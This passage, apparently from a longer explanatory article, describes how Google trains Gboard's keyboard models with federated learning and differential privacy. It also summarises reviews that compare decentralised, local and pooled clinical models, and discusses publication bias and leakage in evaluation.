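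### Keyboard prediction on phones

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is in daily use and relies on federated learning for the models that suggest the next word, complete phrases and correct typing errors (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*).

Google trains multiple language models for its phone keyboard rather than averaging every phone into one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, report that the company had trained and released more than twenty. Separate models suit this task because language is full of concept shift. After "I bought new running", for example, a British user may well type "trainers" and an American "shoes". Where each language or country has its own model, phones merge what they learn only with other phones in their region.

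A next-word model could memorise a phone number or a name, so Google adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one user can affect the result. The server limits the size of each phone's update, sums the updates and adds random noise. A number called ρ (rho) measures the strength of this protection, and smaller values protect more. For a single release of a sum with bell-shaped noise, ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the most that one phone can change the sum and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Xu and colleagues report values of ρ between 0.2 and 2. With Δ = 1, a ρ of 2 requires a σ of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.2 requires a σ of about 1.6, so making ρ ten times smaller takes about three times as much noise.

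The noise reduces accuracy less when there are more participants. Noise of 1.6 in a sum becomes 0.0016 in the average over 1,000 phones, but 0.16 in the average over 10 hospitals. Hospitals can set the limit per patient instead of per hospital, which needs less noise, but a federation of ten small clinics still loses more accuracy by hiding its patients than Google does by hiding one phone among thousands.

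Google's engineers reduce the loss of accuracy further by training the models on public text first, so that they need less training on phones, and by restricting when a phone may take part. Xu and colleagues say the resulting models have "high utility". By 2023, all of Gboard's neural networks for next-word prediction had this protection, and Google required it for future ones. That is indirect evidence that the loss of accuracy was tolerable, because Google can compare models on live users before releasing them. But the company also had legal and commercial reasons to accept some loss.

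Two of the models also used secure aggregation, which reveals to the server only the sum of the phones' updates, not any individual update. Zhang and colleagues expected newer features based on generative AI to rely more on trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator can't inspect. Some of the work could then move from phones to servers, because the hardware would protect the data even after it left the phone.

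Gboard shows that repeated averaging can run for years in a mass-market product. However, these accounts come from Google itself, and to compare the models with ones trained on pooled data, Google would have to collect the typed text it has promised to leave on the phones.

### What the reviews count

*Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) is the largest review of federated learning in medicine. It covers 160 articles published between 2012 and March 2024, with 8,149 comparisons between models. Most of the decentralised models used federated learning, and a few were ensembles.

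| Measure | Decentralised beat local | Pooled beat decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% of comparisons | 78% |
| Dice coefficient | 72% | 78% |
| AUC | 82% | 51% |

Training on pooled data usually gave higher accuracy than decentralised training, but a similar AUC. The two measures can differ because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model gives a sick patient 0.4 and a healthy one 0.2, the order is right, but a cut-off of 0.5 classifies both as healthy. Diniz and colleagues think decentralised training preserves the ranking better than the scale of the scores. If so, hospitals could recover some of the lost accuracy by setting their own cut-offs, as the four sites with the new sepsis model already had to do.

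The decentralised models mostly scored only slightly lower than the pooled ones. Where both models scored at least 0.80, which the reviewers took as the minimum for clinical use, the pooled model's median advantage was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. In up to 18 per cent of comparisons, depending on the measure, only the pooled model reached 0.80.

The comparisons are not independent, since each article supplies about 51 of them on average and a few supply hundreds. Most articles (103 of 160) also tested their models under easy conditions, using patients from the training data or from a random split of the same collection. Another 23 split the data by time or place, 23 used a separate dataset, and 11 were unclear.

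Reviews of single fields show a similar pattern. In *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, only 6 of 68 studies trained across a real network of institutions, and 12 tested the model on outside data. Half split one dataset into simulated hospitals. In *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, 9 of 22 studies used real data from several sites, 6 tested the model at a site left out of training or on other outside data, and one tested it on patients from a later period. Training across real hospitals shows that the software and the agreements work, but a hospital may never use the model in patient care.

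Selective publication can make federation look better than it is. Suppose 100 teams compare a federated model with local ones, and 60 find an improvement. If journals print 90 per cent of the successes and 30 per cent of the failures, readers see 54 successes and 12 failures, a success rate of 82 per cent. The true advantage of decentralised over local training could therefore be much weaker than it appears in the review's figures. The comparison with pooled training is less suspect, because researchers who propose a federated method have little reason to exaggerate how often pooling beats it. Federations that collapsed over contracts or ethics approval leave no accuracy figures, so they cannot appear in a review of results.

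Researchers who test a model on past patients' records can clean the data and wait for missing results, but a model in use has only what staff have entered so far. Past records also contain doctors' decisions, so a federated model trained at 50 hospitals could learn to rely on antibiotic orders, as Epic's did. It would then look accurate at all 50 and at every outside hospital whose doctors behave the same way. To detect this reliance, researchers have to discard every prediction made after the doctors acted, as the Michigan team did with a model already in use at hundreds of hospitals.
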